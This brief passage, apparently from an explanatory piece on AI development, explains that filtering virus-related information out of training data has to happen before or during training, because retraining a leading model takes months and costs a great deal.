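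A developer has to make these choices before or during training. If it learns during a two-week stage that its finished model contains too much information about viruses, it would have to filter the training data and train a new model. For a leading model, that takes months and costs far more than the wait.
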